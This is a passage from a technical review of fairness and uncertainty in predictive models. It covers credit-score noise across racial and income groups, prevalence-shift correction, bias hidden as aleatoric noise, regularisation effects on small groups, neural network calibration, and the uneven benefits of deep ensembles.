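The most detailed test of these ideas comes from US mortgages. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit files of 50 million people to property records, lenders and a marketing database to measure how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. They inferred racial or ethnic minority status from names and addresses, and counted the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income as low-income.

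Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the selective labels problem arises again. Blattner and Nelson instead checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a usable but loose substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, for whom both outcomes are known, 42% of those who fell behind on these other loans also fell behind on the mortgage, and 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage also fell behind on another loan.

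The score's AUROC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else. This could be because a scoring model trained mostly on the majority fits other people badly, or because the files of minority and low-income applicants contain less information about default. To distinguish between these explanations, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. The table gives the AUROC gaps for XGBoost.

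| Method | Gap between non-minority and minority applicants | Gap between higher-income and low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| One model, with the groups weighted equally | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither remedy made a meaningful difference. A simple logistic model had similar gaps and gained just as little, although it is worse than a complex model at inferring people's groups from their files. The remedies are therefore unlikely to have failed only because the complex model had already inferred the groups, leaving nothing for a separate model to add. It seems that the same facts predict default in much the same way in every group, and that some groups' files contain fewer of them.

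The credit score predicted default less accurately for people with few accounts, with an AUROC of 0.72 for those with one or two and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Default was also harder to predict for people who had defaulted before. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by length, default history and whether the person had ever held a mortgage. Differences between groups in how common each type was explained 46% of the AUROC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

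Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which do not appear in ordinary credit files, did not narrow it. Another possible reason is that these people's incomes may be less stable, making a first default harder to predict from any past record, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, part of the gap would remain even if everyone had a full credit file.

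A lower AUROC does not by itself prove that a score is noisier, because people with similar true risks are hard to rank even with a good score. To separate noise from the spread of risk, Blattner and Nelson fitted a structural model, a mathematical description of how lenders decide, to the data. In the model, lenders combine a credit score with everything else they know about an applicant, using the same formula as Aigner and Cain's employer. The study also had to estimate the risk of applicants at the edge of approval. It did this using the timing of regulators' examinations of lending in poorer areas, because banks approve more loans before these examinations. The number of extra defaults per extra loan gives the default rate of borrowers who only just qualify, which was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

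In the fitted model, the noise in the credit score has a variance of 2.46 for minority applicants and 0.50 for others, so its standard deviation is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. For low-income applicants, the noise is only about 1.2 times as large, but their AUROC gap is wider because their true risks are much more alike. The worked example above uses the same ratio of 2.2 but exaggerates the effect on beliefs, because real applicants' risks vary far more than the noise does. The estimates imply that a lender with no other information would give the score a weight of 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others.

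Blattner and Nelson then used the model to work out how many applicants lenders would approve with different information.

| Approval rate | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current information | 54.5% | 37.4% | 17.1 points | 53.5% | 35.7% | 17.8 points |
| Credit score equally precise for both groups | 54.5% | 45.4% | 9.1 points | 53.5% | 36.5% | 17.0 points |

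Equal precision would close nearly half of the gap for minority applicants but hardly any of the gap for low-income applicants, although according to the study's summary it cuts disparities by about half for disadvantaged groups. With more accurate scores, lenders would approve some low-income applicants they now refuse and refuse some they now approve. Among refused minority applicants, the share whom a lender with full knowledge of their risk would approve would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%. Among approved minority applicants, the share whom such a lender would refuse would fall from 14.1% to 5.1%.

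These approval figures and the ratio of 2.2 depend on the structural model. It assumes that risk and noise are normally distributed, that lenders know how noisy the score is for each group, that they compete until they make no profit, and that nothing else about the market changes. Its estimates of borrowers at the edge of approval come from people refinancing homes in poorer areas, and the statistical evidence that examinations shifted lending was weak for low-income borrowers. Equal precision is also hypothetical, since nobody has shown how to achieve it, and refusals themselves keep files thin. The AUROC gaps, the failure of separate models and the link with thin files are firmer findings because they don't depend on these assumptions.

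The study also shows that noise can look like miscalibration. Default rates differ between groups at the same credit score. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise alone produced this pattern when the groups' underlying risks differed, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that the score is systematically too high or too low for one group.

### A training sample with the wrong outcome rate

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) defines a prevalence shift as a change in how common an outcome is within groups, while the features of people with the outcome, and of people without it, stay the same. This can happen when doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that suit one group better, or when a new contraceptive pill affects women but not men. Developers also cause it deliberately when they remove or duplicate records to make a rare outcome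 easier to learn.

A score that was calibrated in the old population will be wrong in the new one, but simple arithmetic can correct it. Let π be the old rate of the outcome in the group and x a person's features. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person has the outcome are

P(outcome | x) / P(no outcome | x) = [P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome)] × [π / (1 − π)]

A prevalence shift leaves the first bracket alone and changes only the second. So the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates' odds. In logarithms, writing logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)) and π′ for the new rate, this becomes a sum:

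logit(new score) = logit(old score) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

Suppose that 10% of a group had a disease in the training data, but 30% have it in the clinic that uses the model. The group's odds of disease are then 3.86 times as high in the clinic (0.429 compared with 0.111). For a person with a score of 0.20, the correction multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 3.86 to give 0.96, which is a corrected score of 0.49. Similarly, 0.05 becomes 0.17 and 0.50 becomes 0.79. Without the correction, the model would give the first person an 80% probability of being healthy, when the correct figure is about 51%.

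As with missed diagnoses, neither an ensemble nor more records from the original source would reveal the error.

Balancing a dataset creates the same error on a larger scale. If a disease affects 2% of patients and a developer trains on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a true risk of 2%. Balancing can also create a difference between groups. If a model has access to group membership, removing half of one group's positive records from the training data halves the odds implied by every score for that group and leaves the other group's scores unchanged.

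If the shift differs between groups, each group needs its own correction. The order of people within a group stays the same, but the order of people from different groups can change.

The estimate of the new rate may be uncertain. If the clinic tests 100 people and finds 30 cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 21% to 39%, and the corrected score could be anything from 0.37 to 0.59. If the clinic takes the rate from records that miss many cases, that error will affect every corrected score. The formula also fails if the disease looks different in the new population. For example, patients at a screening clinic may have milder disease than the hospital patients in the training data, so the same scan is no longer equally strong evidence of disease.

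### Whether uncertainty measures reveal under-representation

A shortage of records should raise epistemic uncertainty, so a gap in uncertainty between groups can reveal the shortage, but only if the model treats the smaller group's cases as unfamiliar. An ensemble that cannot distinguish two groups shows no disagreement, as in the first section's example of 1,000 people, where the shared score was 40 points too low for the smaller group.

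Results from real data are mixed. Kuzucu and colleagues found the expected pattern in a dataset of US incomes with 25,933 White and 2,817 Black people. Epistemic uncertainty was more than 100 times higher for Black people, while aleatoric uncertainty was about the same for both groups. The sizes of these estimates deserve little weight, however, because the reported total uncertainty is smaller than its aleatoric part, which is impossible if the two parts add up to the total. The results table also shows higher epistemic uncertainty for women, the smaller group, but the text describes the gap as one against men.

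In the data on the COMPAS reoffending tool, by contrast, the groups with more records had higher epistemic uncertainty. It was 0.0006 for the 3,175 Black defendants and 0.0004 for the 2,103 White defendants. It was also higher for men, who outnumbered women by four to one. Kuzucu and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure detects problems that a count of records would miss. They suggest that these could include biased labels, but did not test this. Missing cases can make predictions for a group look more certain than they should, as in the previous section's example of an under-diagnosed group, so a gap in uncertainty cannot be a general test for bad labels.

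One example of weak features comes from D-Vlog, a set of YouTube videos for training models to detect depression, with 639 recordings of women and 322 of men. Its creators cut every video at 596 seconds. Depressed women's videos were the longest, at 667 seconds on average, so they lost the most. In a model that used only sound, aleatoric uncertainty was 0.28 for women and 0.22 for men, and accuracy was 63% for women and 75% for men. Lost information is a plausible cause, though nobody retrained the model on full-length videos to check. In a model that used both sound and pictures, the accuracy gap was slightly wider, at 59% against 73%, but aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were each the same for women and men, so comparing uncertainty between the groups would not have revealed the problem.

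*Are generative models fair?* varied the mix of skin tones in the images used to train a model that compresses a photograph into a short code and then reconstructs the picture from it. Each training set had 1,668 images, which were all of light skin, all of dark skin, or half of each. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times and tested each model on 500 images of light skin and 500 of dark skin. Reconstructions of each skin tone improved as its share of the training data grew, but those of dark skin were worse even when the shares were equal. The cause is unclear, since specific skin conditions also differed between the two sets of images and some may be harder to reconstruct.

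The model's uncertainty, measured by the spread of possible codes for an image, was about the same for light and dark skin in all three cases. Even models trained without any images of dark skin were no less certain about it. This is strong evidence against using the spread of codes as a warning sign. It is weaker evidence against ensembles, which measure disagreement between models rather than the spread within one model.

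Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, compared several measures of uncertainty on 108,190 breast X-rays from 33 clinics. Their model classified breast density into four categories. To estimate its uncertainty, they repeated each prediction 100 times, switching off random parts of the network each time. The table gives the model's agreement with radiologists (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and two of the uncertainty measures. One is 1 minus the model's confidence, and the other is the variance across the repeated predictions.

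| | Share of the data | Agreement with radiologists | 1 − confidence | Variance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Hispanic patients | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 4.3 |
| Asian patients | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 3.5 |
| Most common scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.280 | 3.4 |
| Rare scanners | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.270 | 5.9 |

Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race, although agreement was lowest for Hispanic patients. Uncertainty was moderately related to scanner and strongly related to breast density. The variance was 5.0 for extremely dense breasts, which made up 7% of the data, and 3.3 for the most common density category. One likely reason is that an unusual scanner or tissue type changes the image, while a patient's race may do little to make the image differ from those the network was trained on.

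The choice of uncertainty measure also mattered. The model agreed with radiologists least often on images from rare scanners, but it was more confident on these than on images from the most common scanner. The variance across repeated predictions was higher for the rare scanners, so users could have detected the problem from the variance but not from the confidence score.

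## Systematic model error that uncertainty estimates do not register

The variance that picked out the rare scanners in the breast X-ray study measures disagreement between versions of a model. The study produced these versions with dropout, which switches off different parts of the model. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks also rely on disagreement, but the versions in an ensemble differ in their random starting weights, and those in a Bayesian network differ in the weights drawn. In all three methods, the versions usually share the training data, the inputs, the general design and the settings that keep the model simple. If any of these pushes every version towards the same wrong answer, the versions agree and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is small.

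### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a person with features x has the outcome y = f(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². A model trained on one random dataset predicts f̂(x). Averaged over many datasets and training runs, the prediction is f̄(x). The expected squared error on a new person is then

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + E[(f̂ − f̄)²]

This is noise plus squared model bias plus variance. The cross terms vanish because the noise averages to zero whatever the model predicts, and f̂ − f̄ averages to zero by definition. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives the same split for probability forecasts under any proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster does best by stating the true probabilities.

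An analyst with enough models can estimate the variance by comparing them with each other, but estimating the bias requires the true function f. Subtracting the variance from the total error on test data leaves only the sum of noise and squared bias. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly, because both depend on the best possible classifier, which they rarely have. Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces the variance but does not remove the bias its models share.

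*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) proves that the difference between two groups' error rates equals the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance. Disagreement between models can reveal the part that comes from variance, but it does not reveal a gap that comes entirely from bias.

### One average for two groups

Suppose a model has no useful inputs and fits a single average to 10,000 people. Group A has 9,000 of them, with a true mean of 0, and group B has 1,000, with a true mean of 10. Outcomes within each group have a variance of 1.

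The fitted average is 1. Outcomes have a variance of 10 around it, which the model treats as noise. If the analyst repeatedly drew new samples of 10,000 people, the fitted average would have a variance of 10 / 10,000 = 0.001, which is the epistemic part. The model's 95% interval for a new person is therefore 1 ± 1.96 × √10.001, or about −5.2 to 7.2.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
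| True noise variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| True expected squared error | 2 | 82 | 10 |
| Expected squared error according to the model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| People inside the 95% interval | nearly all | 0.3% | 90% |

The model's total uncertainty is right on average, but it is five times too large for A and eight times too small for B. Someone who checked only the pooled coverage would find 90% instead of 95% and might conclude that the intervals were slightly too narrow for everyone.

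With ten times as many people, the epistemic variance would fall to 0.0001, but the interval would barely change and the prediction for B would still be 9 too low. If group membership were added to the inputs instead, the model would predict 10 for B, with a noise variance of 1 and an interval of about 8 to 12. The epistemic variance for B would be 1 / 1,000, the same 0.001 as in the original model. Epistemic variance is supposed to indicate how much the model has yet to learn about B, yet it is the same when the prediction is 9 too low as when it is almost exactly right.

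### Why bias shows up as noise

Many neural networks for numerical outcomes produce two outputs, a prediction f̂ and a noise variance s, and learn both by minimising

(y − f̂)² / (2s) + ½ log s

For people with the same features, the average of (y − f̂)² is σ² + (f − f̂)², because the noise averages zero. Call this sum Q. The average loss is then Q / (2s) + ½ log s. Its slope with respect to s is −Q / (2s²) + 1 / (2s), which is zero when s = Q. The network therefore learns

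s = σ² + (f − f̂)²

which is the true noise plus the squared error of its own prediction. Jiménez and colleagues use this result to argue that bias inflates estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. The formula in the body of their paper counts the noise twice, but the version in its appendix agrees with the derivation here.

If the model in the example could learn a separate noise variance for each group but still had to predict one average for both, it would learn variances of 2 for A and 82 for B. The interval for B would run from about −17 to 19 and contain nearly everyone in the group. Its width would be reasonable given the bad prediction, but the error in that prediction would be wrongly counted as noise. A developer who saw an aleatoric variance of 82 would conclude that outcomes in B are inherently erratic and that nothing more can be learned, although B is exactly as predictable as A.

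Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show the same confusion in an experiment where they knew the true probabilities. The boundary between two classes was curved, but the logistic regression could draw only a straight one. As the training data grew, its forecasts settled at a fixed distance from the true probabilities and stayed more uncertain than those probabilities warranted. Neural networks with one or two hidden units had the same problem even with 20,000 training examples. Uncertainty that remains as data grows is usually classed as noise, but this extra uncertainty vanished when the researchers made the networks wider.

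With only 200 examples, the widest networks erred in the opposite direction. They nearly memorised the data and became overconfident, and a network of intermediate width gave the best forecasts. The formula for s has the same limit, because it describes errors on new cases, and a network that has memorised its training data makes smaller errors on that data than on new cases. Alamri and colleagues conclude that calling uncertainty irreducible means little without stating which of the data, the computing time or the type of model is held fixed.

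Repeated outcomes for the same case can separate noise from bias. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for every X-ray in a set. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one doctor's label per scan, the two situations look identical. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. In the two-group example, the difference between two independent readings from the same person would have a variance of 2, whereas a true noise variance of 10 would make it 20.

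This remedy suits images that several experts can label. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be used for health outcomes that happen once per patient. The same limit applies to whether someone defaults on a particular loan.

### How penalties and priors pull small groups towards the majority

Giving the model group membership does not always remove the bias. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages a model from fitting small differences in the data, a practice called regularisation. Suppose the penalty acts on the difference between the two groups' averages, and A's average is known to be 0. With n people from group B, the estimate for B becomes

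(n × B's average in the data + k × A's average) / (n + k)

The penalty has the same effect as adding k imaginary members of B who all have A's average outcome. A Bayesian prior centred on A's average gives the same formula. With a noise variance of 1, k = 10 corresponds to a prior belief that the groups differ by about 0.3. The table shows what happens if they really differ by 10.

| People from B | Average estimate for B | Squared bias | Variance with the penalty | Variance without it |
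|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.83 | 0.0083 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.0098 | 0.00098 | 0.001 |

The estimate from the smallest sample has the largest bias, and the penalty also reduces its variance the most, to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Models trained on different samples of ten people would give similar estimates, all near 5. The Bayesian 95% interval for B's average would run from about 4.6 to 5.4, even though the true average is 10.

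Penalties remain popular because they often reduce error. If the groups differed by only 0.3, the penalised estimate from ten people would have an expected squared error of 0.048, less than half the 0.1 without a penalty. Using a penalty amounts to assuming that the groups are alike. Developers typically choose its strength to minimise error across everyone, so a group with few records has little influence on that choice.

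Inaccurate inputs can have a similar effect even when the model is fitted without a penalty. According to *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019), measurement error in a feature makes the fitted line too flat, so predictions fall too close to the population average. Errors are largest for groups whose averages are far from the population's.

A weaker penalty does not always narrow the gap in error between groups. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for each group's bias and variance under ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They compared the gap under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. Under a heavy penalty, the two gaps were about equal. As the penalty weakened, the shared model's gap generally became larger than the separate models' gap if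 the model had more parameters than training examples, and smaller if it had fewer.

Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on images of red and green digits after corrupting 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours differed widely in their errors, while a shared network did about equally well on both colours because what it learned from red digits also applied to green ones. A shared model's pull towards the majority pattern harms the smaller group only to the extent that the group follows a different pattern.

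### The argument that epistemic estimates are incomplete

Jiménez and colleagues argue that standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, because they cover only some of the reasons a prediction may be far from the truth. They list five such reasons. The last column is for a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts.

| Source | Meaning | Does a deep ensemble's disagreement include it? |
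|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The best model of this type still differs from the truth | No |
| Estimation bias | Limited data and penalties keep the average trained model away from that best model | No |
| Data uncertainty | A different training sample would give a different model | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | A different random start or order of training would give a different model | Yes |
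| Distributional uncertainty | The model is used on a population unlike its training data | Only where its members extrapolate differently |

The single average in the earlier example has approximation error, and the penalised estimate for B has estimation bias. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention, because a large enough network can represent almost any pattern but still needs penalties to learn from a limited sample.

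The researchers tested the argument on artificial data with one input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, outcomes follow a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. Only about 18% of the points fall below 0.4, so that region resembles a small group with a pattern of its own. A deep ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the curve in that region, which the researchers attribute to regularisation. It gave a high aleatoric estimate where the true noise was close to zero, and a low epistemic estimate where its predictions were most wrong. When they increased the training set from 50 points to 500, the ensemble still overestimated the noise, while its epistemic estimate fell.

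To measure how much of the variance each method captures, they generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across these 200 networks includes both data and procedural uncertainty, so it serves as a reference. Bootstrap ensembles train each member on a different resample of one dataset. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo each approximate the distribution over weights in a Bayesian neural network.

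| Method | Epistemic variance with 100 training points | Epistemic variance with 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

With 500 points, the deep ensemble captured less than a third of the reference variance. Its estimates came much closer after the researchers removed the data component from the reference, as expected for networks all trained on the same data. Resampling should have helped the bootstrap ensemble capture that component, but its total variance was no higher than the deep ensemble's.

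In a second test, the researchers split records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate samples and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. Their figures imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, a much smaller shortfall than on the artificial data.

This evidence supports the claim about deep ensembles better than the general claim. Jiménez and colleagues write that every method's estimates fall below the reference, and they advise users to treat them as lower bounds. With 500 points, however, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave 29 times the reference variance and the Laplace approximation 37 times. The researchers attribute these high values to a failure to learn the curve, so a user could not safely treat them as lower bounds on the variance. The taxi test is also weak evidence about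 bias, because its measure of the true noise came from networks trained on all the trips, and any error those networks shared would be counted as noise.

### A reply based on calibration

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) accepts that bias prevents a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty but argues that the estimates can still be trustworthy "locally", meaning among cases that receive the same set of forecasts from an ensemble's members. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition is that the event happens in these cases as often as the members' average forecast implies, which Hoarau calls epistemic calibration.

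The argument rests on a short identity. Let φ be one member's forecast, m the members' average forecast and v the variance of their forecasts. Let q be the frequency of the event among everyone who receives that same set of forecasts. Then

average of (q − φ)² = (q − m)² + v

If q equals m, the typical squared error of a member is v, the ensemble variance used as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If q differs from m, the error is larger. An evaluator can therefore test the uncertainty estimate by comparing forecasts with outcomes, without knowing anyone's true probability.

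The result is correct, but it measures error against the frequency in a pool of people, whereas Jiménez and colleagues measure it against the true probability for each person's features. In the first section's example of 1,000 people, every member of the ensemble outputs 0.30, so v is zero. The event happens to 30% of the pool, so q equals m and the ensemble is perfectly epistemically calibrated. Yet the true rate is 20% in group A and 70% in group B, and the average squared error against those rates is 0.04.

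Hoarau recognises this difference and presents the two papers as complementary. One of the paper's own theorems strengthens the case against relying on disagreement. In an epistemically calibrated ensemble, once the average forecast is known, the spread of forecasts carries no more information about the outcome, so it cannot show which people have biased forecasts.

The condition would protect group B only if it held within the group as well as in the pool, which is hard to check for a small group. Cases with exactly the same forecasts from ten or more models are rare, so Hoarau sorts cases into bins with similar sets of forecasts. In a simulation with known probabilities, about 200 bins worked well with 10,000 test cases, or 50 cases per bin. A group that made up 2% of those cases would have 200 members, an average of one per bin. With only four bins, each would again hold about 50 cases,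 but if the event happened to 30% of them, the margin of error would still be about 13 percentage points. Such wide bins would also mix people with different forecasts, whose errors could cancel out. Keeping 50 cases in each of 200 bins would take 10,000 test cases from the group itself.

The summary score is also easy to misread because it is on a squared scale. By the identity, the average squared error differs from v by (q − m)², so a score of 0.01 can correspond to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

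A simpler check is to compare a group's average prediction with its average outcome on cases kept out of training, in line with the advice of Jiménez and colleagues to assess bias separately from epistemic uncertainty. In the two-group example, ten people from B would be enough, because their average outcome would be about 10, give or take 0.6, while the model predicts 1. Yes-or-no outcomes require more people. If the group's rate is near 30%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 people, and to within 5 points about 320. This check can find errors that run in the same direction across the group, but errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

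## Network architecture, training objectives and ensembles

Developers choose a network's design, size and training objective mainly for accuracy, speed and cost. These choices also change the model's confidence, and the change may differ between groups. Most studies measure only the average change across all cases, so for several common techniques the effect on each group is unknown.

### Why fitting the training data raises confidence

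Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for each case is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the recorded answer. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the network's answer was already right. With two possible answers, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the recorded answer is −(1 − p), which never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps raising confidence after the network classifies every training case correctly. The network also gives high confidence to new cases, some of which it gets wrong.

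*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) attributes the overconfidence of the image classifiers of the time to the size of the networks and the way they were trained. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, a 110-layer network's errors on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training. The cross-entropy on those images got worse over the same period, because the network's probability estimates were deteriorating even as it chose more correct answers. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the ECE, even beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) quotes one result from the 2017 paper, a network with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

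The same process can harm one group more than another even when it treats their training cases alike. A network that fits both groups' training cases perfectly may be about equally confident on new cases from each group but less accurate for one. The tree-based model in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* was similarly confident across groups but not equally accurate. Guo and colleagues did not compare groups of people.

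### Architecture and size

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on familiar images. On altered or unusual images, larger models were better calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. For one network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, the ECE after a simple correction was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause of the differences between families.

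In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs from the web. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. One likely reason is that some recent training recipes lower the target probability for the right answer from 1 to a value such as 0.9, so the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.9. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in architecture and pretraining, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

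Correcting a model's average underconfidence can make it overconfident on a less typical group. Suppose a model assigns 77% confidence to every image, and is right on 86% of typical images and 77% of those from a small group. It is underconfident overall but correctly calibrated for the small group. If the developer raises every confidence by 9 points to fix the average, the model becomes overconfident by 9 points on the small group.

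Hekler and colleagues saw something similar when they corrected models on ordinary images using temperature scaling and tested them on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of image corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. The study did not test demographic groups, so it remains an open question whether the same effect occurs for a group that is unusual in the training data.

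Results on web photographs also transfer poorly to medical images. On all four biomedical datasets in the study (X-ray, ultrasound, skin and retinal images), convolutional networks, which combine nearby pixels in small patches, were better calibrated than transformers. A developer who relied on the ImageNet figures for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, would have rejected the better-calibrated type of network.

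Studies that do compare groups usually measure errors, and the two described here don't show what happens to confidence. *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025) found that architecture affected accuracy and the gap between groups more than the choice of loss function did. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) found in theory that making a regression model very large generally reduces the minority group's error or leaves it unchanged. In its classification simulations, a larger model helped the minority group when the features predicted the outcome in broadly the same direction in both groups, and harmed it when the directions were opposed.

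### Bias amplification and overconfidence

A classifier can also exaggerate a difference between groups in its training data. Researchers call this bias amplification and measure it by comparing the model's predictions with the labels. This is narrower than amplification as defined earlier, which compares outcomes with and without an uncertainty estimate in use.

A system can amplify bias even when its model is calibrated. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have a positive label, and group is the model's only useful input. Its best estimates are 0.60 and 0.40, which are calibrated within each group. If the system reports the more likely label, it predicts positive for everyone in A and negative for everyone in B, which widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100. Overconfident estimates of 0.90 and 0.10 would produce the same predictions.

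Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested how the effect depends on the model. They randomly labelled the classes in standard image sets "positive" or "negative", and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a strong but imperfect clue to the label. They then trained networks that differed in depth, width and the penalty on large weights.

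Bias amplification was lowest for networks of intermediate capacity. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to recognise. Large networks can recognise both the object and the inversion, and may use the inversion to increase their confidence, which lowers the training loss. Amplification was highest early in training, before the networks had learned to recognise the objects, which supports the first explanation. When the researchers swapped the roles of object and inversion, so that the label was easier to recognise than the group, the networks reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it.

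Bias amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with network capacity, but bias amplification fell with capacity among small networks and rose among large ones. Reducing the training data increased ECE throughout, while bias amplification first rose and then fell. ECE is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the answers given to each group. The weight penalty that minimised bias amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that maximised accuracy.

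These groups were inverted images. Hall and colleagues measured ECE for all images together, so the experiment cannot show whether large networks are more overconfident for one group, though their explanation suggests this might be the case.

Calibration may matter more when a model's answers become training data for its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated this with image classifiers that labelled some of the new data in each round. The bias grew less when the first model had a smaller calibration error. Here too, the biases concerned kinds of object, such as dogs and ships.

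### Who benefits from an ensemble

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves both accuracy and calibration, but some people benefit more than others. To measure this difference, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained ten networks for each combination of five architectures and four tasks, and repeated this five times. Three tasks were to classify faces in the FairFace dataset by age (under 40 or not), gender or race (White or not). The fourth was to identify chest X-rays with no finding in the CheXpert dataset. They also tested the face networks on UTKFace, a separate dataset of photographs.

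The table compares ensembles of ten models with their average member. Figures are in percentage points, except the gain for CheXpert, which is in AUROC multiplied by 100. The positive rate is the share of a group's cases that the model classifies as positive, and the true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that it classifies as positive.

| Test data and task | Groups compared by | Gain from the ensemble | Change in the gap in positive rates | Change in the gap in true positive rates |
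|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace, gender | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace, age | Gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace, race | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Age | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Gender | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| CheXpert, no finding | Race | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

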